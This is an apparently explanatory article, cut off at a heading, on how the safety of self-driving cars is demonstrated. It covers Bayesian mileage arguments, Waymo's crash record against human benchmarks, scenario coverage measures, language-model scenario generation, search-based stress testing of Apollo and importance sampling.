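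In conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues outline, engineers state only what their evidence supports instead of specifying a complete prior distribution. They then consider every prior distribution consistent with that statement and report the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the engineers are willing to say only that there is a probability θ that the car meets a design goal of at most *a* failures per mile. They want to claim that its rate is no higher than *b*, which is less strict than *a*. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly *a*, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above *b*, where the claim is false but a clean record is most likely to occur anyway. After *n* failure-free miles, the probability that the claim is true is at least

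θe^(−*an*) / [θe^(−*an*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*bn*)]

The next table takes *b* as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and gives the failure-free distance needed to raise this probability to 95%.

| Initial probability that the car meets its goal | Goal is a tenth of the human rate | Goal is half the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million miles | 540 million miles |
| 80% | 159 million miles | 286 million miles |
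| 90% | 76 million miles | 137 million miles |

Good prior evidence can greatly reduce the driving needed, but weak evidence does not reduce it at all, and the first row requires more than the 275 million miles given by the simple formula. If the goal is the same as the claim, no amount of driving raises the guaranteed probability above θ, because under the least favourable prior, a car that meets the claim then has almost the same failure rate as one that narrowly misses it, so road miles cannot distinguish them.

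The table also shows how the method could be abused. An engineer who starts at 95% needs no driving, so an assessor has to ask where the 95% came from. The record of the previous software release is an obvious source, but an update can introduce a new fault, as the update behind the school-bus recall did.

Software reliability growth models also use data from earlier versions. They fit a curve to the failures that developers have found and fixed, then extend it into the future. Zhao and colleagues caution that these models are especially problematic for highly reliable software, and that even a model with a good record on a system can occasionally be badly wrong.

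### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest public record of driverless miles on its Safety Impact Data Hub. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its fleet's crashes with the number human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts any crash in which something touched the Waymo car, regardless of fault, unless the car was properly parked.

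| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The reductions are Waymo's figures, and the counts are calculated from them. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human crash rate is known exactly. Chance alone can't explain differences this large. The intervals would be wider if crashes came in clusters, as they might when one software fault affects many cars.

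The benefit varies with the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against 93 for human drivers, and 9 with cyclists, against 65. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48% (88 against 169). Even a careful car has less control over whether it is hit from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

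Teoh and colleagues independently checked the crash record up to the end of 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while human drivers generally don't call the police about a scratched bumper. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, those 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

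This second analysis supports the main finding using a different definition of a crash, although it relies on the same company reports and on Waymo's own mileage. Some of its detailed results are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on only three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. In Austin, the overall rate was 3% higher, also based on a small sample.

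### Unreported crashes and different streets

The human crash rate is harder to measure than Waymo's own. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so if some of those also go unreported, the hub understates Waymo's advantage there.

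Crash rates are higher in dense city centres, where robotaxis find many of their passengers, so the hub gives more weight to human crashes where Waymo drives most. Teoh and colleagues' benchmark covers whole urban areas, without this weighting or a correction for unreported crashes. The table compares the fleet's injury-crash rate per million miles with both benchmarks.

| Area | Waymo's cars, to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | Teoh and colleagues' human rate, 2021–24 | Reduction on each benchmark |
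|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% or 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% or 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% or 50% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% or 63% |

In San Francisco, the higher benchmark is five times the lower one, and the choice between them changes the result far more than sampling error does. The lower benchmark is almost certainly unfair to Waymo because it includes quieter streets around the Bay and counts only human crashes that the police recorded, while Waymo's count includes every alleged injury. When Teoh and colleagues limited Waymo's crashes to those that a person would have reported, they found a 76% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The accuracy of the higher benchmark depends on how well the weighting works. Waymo's cars do better than human drivers on either benchmark, but the evidence that they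 have 90% fewer crashes is weaker than the evidence that they have about half as many or fewer.

Neither benchmark can account for everything that affects risk. The mileage data behind the hub are annual averages, so they cannot show whether Waymo drives more at night, when crash rates are higher. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% for human drivers. Converting these shares into crash rates would require the miles driven in each condition.

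Empty cars also reduce injuries. Of the 64 driverless crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a Waymo with nobody inside, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% when the car was occupied. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction in injuries, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. That is appropriate for testing whether Waymo improves on present traffic, but a sober driver in a new car is a tougher comparison. According to Waymo, a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. No comparable mileage figures exist for sober and attentive drivers alone.

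### Old software and rare deaths

The 271.3 million miles in Waymo's hub were driven on many software releases, and recent releases count for more only because the fleet has grown. An earlier edition of the hub stops at 220.6 million miles in March 2026, so subtracting it from the later one isolates the three months in between. In those 50.7 million miles the cars had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before. A drop that large would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, so it is weak evidence of improvement, but it gives no sign that recent performance is worse than the average.

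Waymo recorded no serious-injury crashes in the same three months, when human drivers would have had about eight. That difference would be significant even for a single quarter, but the count could still rise because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until a police report confirms the serious injury.

Results for a single city can rest on very few expected crashes. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars had driven in Atlanta, where they had none. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same record. By June the expected number had risen to 1.9 and the chance had fallen to 15%, yet the hub's figure for Atlanta is a 100% reduction.

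Deaths are even rarer. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over the same distance in those areas, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of recording none. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

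At the same human rate, 271.3 million miles would result in about six involvements in fatal crashes. A count of zero or one would be significantly below that at the 95% level, but a count of two would not. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since both usually come from violent collisions. But this inference from injuries to deaths would fail if the car had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal.

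### How a low average can hide a repeated failure

A failure that is frequent within one uncommon scenario may hardly affect the fleet's average crash rate.

School buses show how small the effect can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped bus with its signals on once every 50,000 miles and wrongly drives past one in 20. A fleet covering two million miles a week then illegally passes two stopped buses every week. If one pass in 1,000 injures a child, the fault causes one injury crash per billion miles. That would raise Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.670 to 0.671 per million miles, a change nobody would see in the crash data. The fleet would drive for nearly ten years, on average, before the first injury.

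The fleet's low crash rate is consistent with its recalls. Most of these failures are not counted in the crash rate, because passing a bus without hitting anyone is not a crash. The hub's comparison also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes that Waymo's cars kept entering in 2026.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes driving on public roads as necessary but ineffective at covering rare, complex situations. Under the failure-free formula, testers need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the car passes fewer than one stopped school bus in 1,000. If the car encounters one stopped bus every 50,000 miles, that takes 150 million miles, all with the same software.

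## Choosing scenarios and measuring how much they cover

At one second each, a simulator can stage 3,000 encounters with a stopped school bus in under an hour, while collecting them on the road would take 150 million miles of driving. But testers have to choose which scenarios to simulate, rather than taking whatever the car meets on the road. They collect events from a source, group them into logical scenarios, pick concrete values, run the tests and judge the results. A dangerous scenario can be missed at any of these stages.

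### Recordings, crash reports and expert models

Recorded traffic shows what people do on real roads and how often. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) used drone footage of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the car under test. A program then searched the movements around each one for ten categories of scenario, such as following a vehicle at a steady speed, and found over 200,000 examples in total.

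A recorded drive can stop testing the intended manoeuvre when the software changes. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, give the example of a car that moves into a gap between two others. One version of the software leaves too little distance, and the test exposes the fault. A later version keeps larger distances, which makes the gap too small, so the car stays in its lane and the same recording no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that reusing recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

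Crash reports describe situations that have already hurt someone. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to turn these reports into simulator scripts. Its examples include a head-on collision on a bend and a driver who crossed the centre line in poor visibility. But *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) notes that a crash can't be replicated completely because the car under test makes its own decisions. Reports of crashes by human drivers also contain few of the mistakes peculiar to machines, such as braking for a road sign.

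Experts can help generate scenarios that nobody has recorded. They list the elements of the operational design domain and the relations between them in an ontology, a structured vocabulary that a program can use to combine roads, weather and road users. The program can generate a scenario in which a wheelchair user crosses the road in a hailstorm, but the ontology contains no information about how often that happens.

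### Scenarios from language models

Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models to turn plain-language descriptions into scenario scripts, often in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenarios. Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Chat2Scenic*, tested this on 123 descriptions from UN vehicle regulations, American crash data and a public driving benchmark. Their program splits each description into the road layout, the car under test, the other road users and any restrictions, then writes the code for one part at a time, using similar examples as a guide.

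In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) give their model the easier task of adding a fault, such as dropped camera frames, to a working script. They trained it on 600 corrected examples and tested it on 200 other combinations of scenario and fault.

| Task | Method | Scripts that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Write a script from a description | Earlier method: write the whole script at once | 16% |
| | Earlier method: assemble stored pieces of code | 30% |
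| | *Chat2Scenic*: write one part at a time | 76% |
| Add a fault to a working script | One attempt, without extra training | 53% to 55% |
| | *FaultGene*: after training on corrected examples | 85% to 89% |

A script that runs may still show the wrong scene. A human evaluator compared the *Chat2Scenic* scripts that ran with their descriptions and gave them an average score of 76%. Multiplying this score by the share of scripts that ran gives an overall accuracy of 58%. Road layouts scored 91%, but moving road users, whose behaviour is usually the focus of the test, scored only 58%.

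The results depend heavily on the model. The 76% came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, while none of five smaller open models produced more than two working scripts out of 123. Newer models may well do better, but testers will still need a way to catch the remaining errors.

One solution is to give the language model less to do. In *PlannerForge* (2026), it interprets the request and selects the car to test, while conventional software builds the map and the vehicles' paths. The model therefore can't generate a road that leads nowhere. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which produces variations on known failures, uses a program to check each scene before it runs. The program rejects scenes in which two vehicles overlap at the start, and if the original failure involved a red light, it checks that the new route still passes a traffic light.

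Automatic corrections can distort a test suite, however. When *Chat2Scenic* can't identify the weather in a description with enough confidence, it defaults to clear weather at noon. Each of these scripts may run without errors, but a suite with many of them will contain too little rain and darkness.

Language models can also search for difficult scenarios. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One model proposed layouts, a second criticised them, and the simulation results guided the next proposals. The 512 layouts from this process caused more failures and collisions than 512 random ones.

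The model's layouts also covered less of the space. They usually had ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most the rules allowed, and the obstacles tended to lie along eight compass directions. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten obstacles. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the method alongside random generation, which seems right, since a robot could have a fault that appears only with three obstacles in an irregular pattern.

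### From recorded events to a distribution

Suppose a camera at the British pedestrian crossing records 500 people stepping out in front of approaching cars. A program needs a rule to extract these events, such as that a pedestrian enters the crossing while a car is within 80 metres. For each event, it then measures the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance between them. Testers fit a probability distribution to the 500 sets of measurements, which gives the logical scenario probabilities as well as ranges, and then draw concrete scenarios from the distribution.

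The fit is least reliable for unusual values. Suppose 499 people walk at about 1.4 metres per second, nearly all between 0.9 and 1.9, and one child runs at 4. A normal distribution fitted to all 500 speeds would almost never produce a runner, although one person in 500 ran. Testers could model walkers and runners separately, but one child's speed is little evidence of how fast other children run.

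Parameters can also depend on one another. Suppose a fifth of the cars are travelling faster than 50 km/h and a fifth are within 20 metres of the crossing, but only 1% are both, because drivers slow down as they approach. If testers draw speed and distance independently, 4% of their scenarios will have a fast car close to the crossing, which is four times the real share. Independent draws can also make a combination too rare. Rain reduces both grip and visibility, so drawing the two independently produces too few scenarios in which both are poor.

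The recorded speeds also belong to human drivers, and an automated car may approach the crossing differently.

### Deciding whether the car passed

A scenario becomes a test only when someone specifies what should happen. ISO 34505, an international standard from June 2025, gives a procedure for this. According to BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, each test case needs an objective, inputs, steps, a platform to run on and expected results. An oracle is the program that compares the outcome with the expected result.

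An oracle can be wrong in two ways, which *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls false rejection and false acceptance. Suppose a car approaches the crossing at 48 km/h, responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs about 21 metres to stop. A pedestrian steps off the near kerb and walks across the seven-metre road at 1.4 metres per second.

| Distance when she steps out | What happens | What the result is worth |
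|---|---|---|
| 15 metres | The car hits her even if it brakes as hard as it can | A failure reveals no fault in the software (false rejection) |
| 35 metres | A car that doesn't brake passes about a metre behind her | The car passes if the oracle looks only for collisions, and fails if it must stop for anyone on the crossing |
| 80 metres | She reaches the other side a second before the car arrives | A car that never detected her passes (false acceptance) |

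All three tests lie within the ranges of the logical scenario, and a coverage tool would count each of them.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports tests of eight openly available autopilots, most of which could pass a hard test and fail an easier version of it. Such a system might stop for a pedestrian at 35 metres but not at 45, where stopping is easier. A pass is therefore evidence about one concrete scenario but only weak evidence about similar ones, so testers can't treat the rest of the logical scenario as covered.

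### Two recent measures of coverage

Coverage is measured against a catalogue of scenario categories. The ten categories of de Gelder and colleagues accounted for about 75% of the time in the motorway recordings. Adding an eleventh category, for driving with no vehicle ahead, would raise this to 100% without any new recordings. The addition may be sensible, but it shows that coverage figures are comparable only if they refer to the same catalogue. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found no standard measures for evaluating generated scenarios.

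The first practical obstacle is labelling. A person takes 10 to 15 minutes to decide which kinds of conflict a recorded scene contains, so 90,000 scenes would take one person about ten working years. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, trained a small neural network to do this for scenes from the test fleet of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company. They used 68 types of conflict from an American study of human driving, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. The training had three steps:

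1. A largely automatic set of rules, written by experts, labelled 10,000 scenes.
2. The researchers used 8,000 of these to train a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and the model labelled the remaining 80,000 scenes.
3. They trained the small network, SCOUT, to reproduce the model's labels from data that the vehicle's perception system had already computed.

On 2,000 test scenes, the large model had an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT had 0.80. The F1 score combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are reported, and a perfect score is 1. SCOUT took seven seconds per scene, compared with 69 for the large model, so processing all 90,000 scenes on one graphics processor would take eight days instead of 72.

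Yildiz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the labels but did not calculate the coverage of a test suite. For rare conflicts, a small error rate can distort that calculation. If the fleet has never met a type of conflict but SCOUT wrongly reports it in one scene in 1,000, that type appears 90 times in the data and looks well covered. SCOUT also relies on the vehicle's own perception system. If that system misses a cyclist at dusk, SCOUT may miss the conflict too, and the team will not learn that it happened.

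Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe the traffic in each scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that one road user follows the other, travels beside it or comes towards it. The researchers drew up 18 patterns of two to five road users and used a program to search each scene for them. The same three-vehicle pattern can be found in a scene with three vehicles or thirty, whereas a covering array needs a fixed list of parameters.

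They compared 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator.

| Pattern | Share of recorded scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle follows another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| The vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

The 0.3% amounts to about six simulated scenes. A tester who checked only whether the pattern was present would call it covered, but the comparison with real traffic shows a large gap. There were also gaps within patterns. When a vehicle had one car ahead and another beside it, the car beside it rarely travelled at 43 to 54 km/h in the simulation, though this was common on real roads. The researchers generated the simulated traffic with their own partly random script, so the gaps are faults of that script,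 and CARLA could probably fill them.

The 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes, which represent road users. The graphs omit weather, light and anything that blocks the view, so a pedestrian behind a parked van is represented the same way as one in plain sight.

### Why full coverage does not measure risk

A team could reach 100% on any of these measures without knowing how often its car will fail. Zhao and colleagues write the overall failure probability as a sum over all the logical scenarios:

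*θ* = Σ *θ*ᵢ · *Op*ᵢ

Here *θ*ᵢ is the probability that the car fails in logical scenario *i*, and *Op*ᵢ is that scenario's share of everything the car meets in service. The next table shows this calculation for a catalogue of three scenarios, using invented numbers.

| Logical scenario | Share in service | Failure probability | Failures per million scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 89.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 |
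| A pedestrian in plain view crosses | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| All | 100% | | 20.9 |

Testing each scenario once gives full coverage of this catalogue, but the risk depends on the two middle columns, which coverage does not measure. If the car fails in 1% of encounters with the van, 100 tests of that scenario still have a 37% chance of missing the failure. If the car moves to a district with more parked vans, where the third scenario makes up 1% of encounters, the total rises to about 111 failures per million, while coverage stays at 100%.

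Testers can estimate the failure probability of one logical scenario by drawing its concrete scenarios from the operational profile. In practice they usually favor harder scenarios, and must then weight the results to correct for this. This method is called importance sampling.

The sum also needs a term for every scenario the catalogue leaves out. The team doesn't know what share of service these scenarios make up or how likely the system is to fail in them.

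### Random tests and selected tests

The number of faults found is a poor guide to the gain in safety, even though testers select hard scenarios because they expect to find more faults that way. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of these faults prevents about one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten over the same period.

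Zhao and colleagues therefore compare methods by how much risk remains after the tests. In the simplest version of their model, the car has one fault, which makes it fail in a fraction *q* of the scenarios it meets in service. The testers run *t* independent tests. If any test reveals the fault, they remove it completely and the failure probability drops to zero; otherwise it stays at *q*.

A random test, drawn from the operational profile, finds the fault with probability *q*, so the expected failure probability after *t* tests is *q*(1 − *q*)^*t*. A selected test finds it with some other probability *d*, which gives *q*(1 − *d*)^*t*. The table shows the result of 1,000 tests for a fault that the car meets once in 1,000 scenarios.

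| Tests | Chance that one test finds the fault | Chance that all 1,000 miss it | Expected failure probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| Selected, aimed well | 0.003 | 5% | 0.00005 |
| Selected, aimed badly | 0.0005 | 61% | 0.00061 |

Selection is better only if *d* is greater than *q*. The testers can't check this in advance, because they would have to know where the fault is. A team that concentrates on pedestrians at night will do worse than chance if the fault concerns lorries in bright sun.

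The same thing can happen when testers divide their effort equally among the scenarios in a catalogue. Suppose there are 100 logical scenarios with ten tests each, and the tests within each logical scenario follow the operational profile. Suppose also that the fault lies entirely within one logical scenario and still causes a failure in one of every 1,000 scenarios overall.

| Share in service of the scenario with the fault | Failures within that scenario | Chance that its ten tests miss the fault | Expected failure probability afterwards |
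|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 2 | 0.1% | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 35% | 0.00035 |
| 20% | 1 in 200 | 95% | 0.00095 |

Random testing leaves 0.00037 in every row. Testing every scenario equally is far better when the fault lies in a rare scenario, which random tests would hardly ever reach, but much worse when it lies in a common one, because 990 of the 1,000 tests go to other scenarios. A sensible team would probably use both methods.

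If 1,000 tests drawn at random from the operational profile produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 0.003. They can't give such a figure for scenarios selected in another way unless they know how those scenarios relate to the operational profile.

Like Koopman's arithmetic, the model assumes that every repair works. It also represents only one fault. Zhao and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and its main result, that neither method is always better, doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

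### When to stop looking for new scenarios

The scenarios missing from the catalogue add an unknown amount to the risk, but their share in service can be estimated. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the types of scenario that have appeared exactly once:

share of unseen types ≈ number of types seen once / number of scenarios recorded

If a team has recorded 10,000 scenarios and 12 types appear only once, the estimate is that about 12/10,000, or 0.12%, of future scenarios will be of a type the team has never seen. This works because if the team removed one of the 10,000 recordings at random, the chance that its type did not appear among the other 9,999 would be exactly 12 in 10,000. The chance that the next new recording is of a type missing from the existing 10,000 should be nearly the same.

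For Koopman's hypothetical billion test miles, the estimate is close to zero if there are 100 common types of surprise, because almost none of those types appears only once. If there are 100,000 rare types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a type seen only once, so the estimate is 99%.

As with test images, the recordings must be independent draws from the operational profile. If a car waiting in a queue films the same overturned lorry ten times, a scenario type that should count as seen once counts as seen ten times, and the estimate of the unseen share comes out too low. Even if the estimate is right, a small unseen share can account for much of the risk if the car handles those scenarios badly.

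Hauer and colleagues base their stopping rule on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of football stickers. Each type of scenario is a sticker, and each recorded scenario is a packet with one sticker. The team has already catalogued the known types, so the method adds a hypothetical unseen type and gives it a probability, such as one in 1,000. Repeated computer simulations then estimate how many recordings are needed for a 95% chance of seeing every type, including the new one. If the team has more recordings than this and has found no new type, it can stop collecting.

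A motorway catalogue of 15 types needs 2,991 recordings. This is close to three divided by the probability of the hypothetical missing type, as in the formula for failure-free miles, because that type is much rarer than the others and so takes the longest to find. If the missing type occurs once in 10,000 scenarios, the catalogue needs about 30,000 recordings, and if it occurs once in 100,000, about 333,000. A city catalogue with several known types as rare as one in 10,000 needs about 46,000 recordings even when the missing type is ten times more common, because the collection must also include all the rare known types.

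This rule also assumes that the recordings are independent and that the probabilities stay constant. Hauer and colleagues warn against collecting all the data on one straight ten-kilometre stretch of motorway, because recordings made there would never show what happens at a junction, however many there were.

The rule applies to one missing type at a time, while the Good-Turing estimate covers all missing types together. Suppose 1,000 types each occur once in a million scenarios. After 30,000 recordings, the team can be confident that it has not missed any single type that occurs as often as once in 10,000 scenarios. But the 1,000 rare types together make up 0.1% of traffic, and the team has seen only about 30 of them. Nearly all of those will have appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate will be close to the correct 0.1%.

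Both methods depend on what counts as a type. If the catalogue has a single entry for pedestrians on a crossing, a woman under an umbrella does not count as a new type, and the team may stop before anyone has tested whether the detector can recognise her. Hauer and colleagues' rule does not determine how many tests each type needs, which they treat as a separate question.

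## Searching for rare failures and estimating how often they occur

Some failures need such an unusual combination of parameter values that a tester who draws scenarios at random will rarely see one, even within a single logical scenario. She can use any search method if she only wants to find such a failure so that developers can fix it. But to estimate how often it will happen in service, she must also record how she chose her tests so that she can weight the results.

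### Searching for a failure

In search-based testing, a program repeatedly proposes a scenario, runs it in a simulator, scores how close it came to a failure, and uses the score to choose the next scenario. The score matters because most tests end in a pass, and a pass alone doesn't show which scenarios came closer to failure. At the pedestrian crossing, the score could be the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. If the car passed three metres from her in one test and one metre in another, the program would next try small variations of the second.

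Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, used such a loop on the planner of Baidu Apollo 7.0, an open-source, production-grade driving system. They read the code and found 80 possible transitions between Apollo's driving modes, such as from following a lane to handling a stop sign, and could simulate 30 of them. They combined these 30 with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other vehicle, such as cutting in while slowing down, which gave 712 starting scenarios. The program then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed, and kept the variants with the best scores for the next round. The score combined the distance between the vehicles with how far Apollo strayed from the centre and direction of its lane.

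In 20,635 tests, Apollo behaved hazardously 520 times. Kim and colleagues sorted these events by hand into 156 cases and traced them to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In at least 407 of the 520 events, the car stopped permanently, missed its destination or failed to carry out an emergency stop, rather than colliding with something. In one case, the car got stuck because Apollo would change lanes only if the lane centres were within 3.8 metres of each other, and these were 3.88 metres apart. Apollo reported no reason for the failure. In another, the car reliably detected a stopped vehicle from 20 metres away and needed only 6.5 metres to stop, but hit it because the software that smooths the ride prevented full braking. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes and saw no side effects.

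They also compared the method with random testing, giving each nine hours. Random testing found four distinct faults, all in the first three hours, while the full method found ten. With either the code-based starting scenarios or the scoring loop removed, the method found seven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that both parts help. The search used only one other vehicle, so it could not find failures that require two other vehicles.

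The gap between 520 events and 15 causes is typical of search, which tends to find the same failure repeatedly. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 reported scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

A list of failures also doesn't show the range of conditions under which each one occurs. To find this range, Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, searched for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, varying both the scenario and the outputs of the learned component. A genetic algorithm, the kind of mutate-and-select search used on Apollo, works poorly with so many variables, so Sharifi split the problem into smaller searches that work together. In a driving simulator, this method found more of the boundary than an ordinary genetic algorithm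 did. The boundary is probabilistic because simulated pedestrians may behave differently each time.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are likely, not just possible. A program controls a disturbance throughout a simulated drive and uses reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, to find disturbances that cause a crash. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position.

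1. At each time step, the program adds an error to the perceived position. Its reward is higher for small errors, which are more probable, than for large ones.
2. The simulator runs the truck's software until the vehicles collide or the scenario ends.
3. If they did not collide, the program receives a penalty, which grows with the smallest distance between them.
4. The program adjusts its choice of errors and starts again.

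The researchers compared this with diffusion-based failure sampling, which starts from random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce more like them, and repeats the process.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | | |
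| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The fourth column shows that adaptive stress testing's large apparent advantage depends on extremely improbable errors. If the runs were of similar length, a difference of about 1,380 in the natural logarithm makes its errors less probable by a factor of roughly 10^600, so such failures would almost never happen under the assumed noise. Nearly all of them also followed one pattern, a problem called mode collapse. The errors found by the diffusion method were about as probable as those in random sampling, and its failures were more varied. However, four of its nine collisions were unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can.

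An engineer should still examine improbable failures before dismissing them, because the noise model can underestimate their probability. Like the taxiing proof, the model draws a new error at every time step, so it assigns almost no probability to the steady error of a misaligned sensor.

Neither search gives a failure rate. Only the random sampling does, and it found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which gives 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 0.15%. This bound applies only to this scenario and this noise in the simulator, and Warner and colleagues did not study how closely the simulator matches real roads.

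### What plain sampling costs

Suppose a car fails with probability *p* in each run, and a tester simulates *n* independent runs drawn from the operational profile. She can expect *np* failures, and the count varies by about its square root. The relative standard error of her estimate is therefore

√(*np*)/*np* = 1/√(*np*)

Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10% requires observing about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that requires about 10^8 runs. At one second per run, they would take one computer more than three years. Ten thousand computers would finish in under three hours at that speed, but a simulation of complete driving software can take minutes per run.

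### Importance sampling

Importance sampling avoids most of these runs by weighting the results of deliberately more dangerous traffic. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of run *x* in real traffic and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate after *N* runs, in the form given by *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026), is

estimated failure probability = (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

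where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if run *i* ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P*/*Q* is the weight of the run. If the tester has made a run 10,000 times more likely than it is in reality, a failure in that run counts for only a ten-thousandth.

Suppose a vehicle cuts in sharply in one run out of 20,000, and the car under test crashes in one out of 50 such cut-ins. The car then crashes once in 20,000 × 50 = 1,000,000 runs. If the tester makes the vehicle cut in sharply in half of all runs, the car crashes in one run out of 100, and each run with a cut-in has a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2), or 10^−4. In 10,000 runs she sees about 100 crashes. Their weights add up to 100 × 10^−4 = 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the correct crash rate, 10^−6 per run. Because the estimate rests on 100 crashes of equal weight, its error is again about 10%, with a ten-thousandth of the runs.

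The principle also works outside the simulator. Betschinske and colleagues discuss test drives that concentrate on selected stretches of road, and suggest that importance sampling could quantify the benefit. If a fleet spends half its test miles on roads that make up 5% of its miles in service, each failure on those roads counts as a tenth of a failure in the estimated failure rate.

### How the estimate goes wrong

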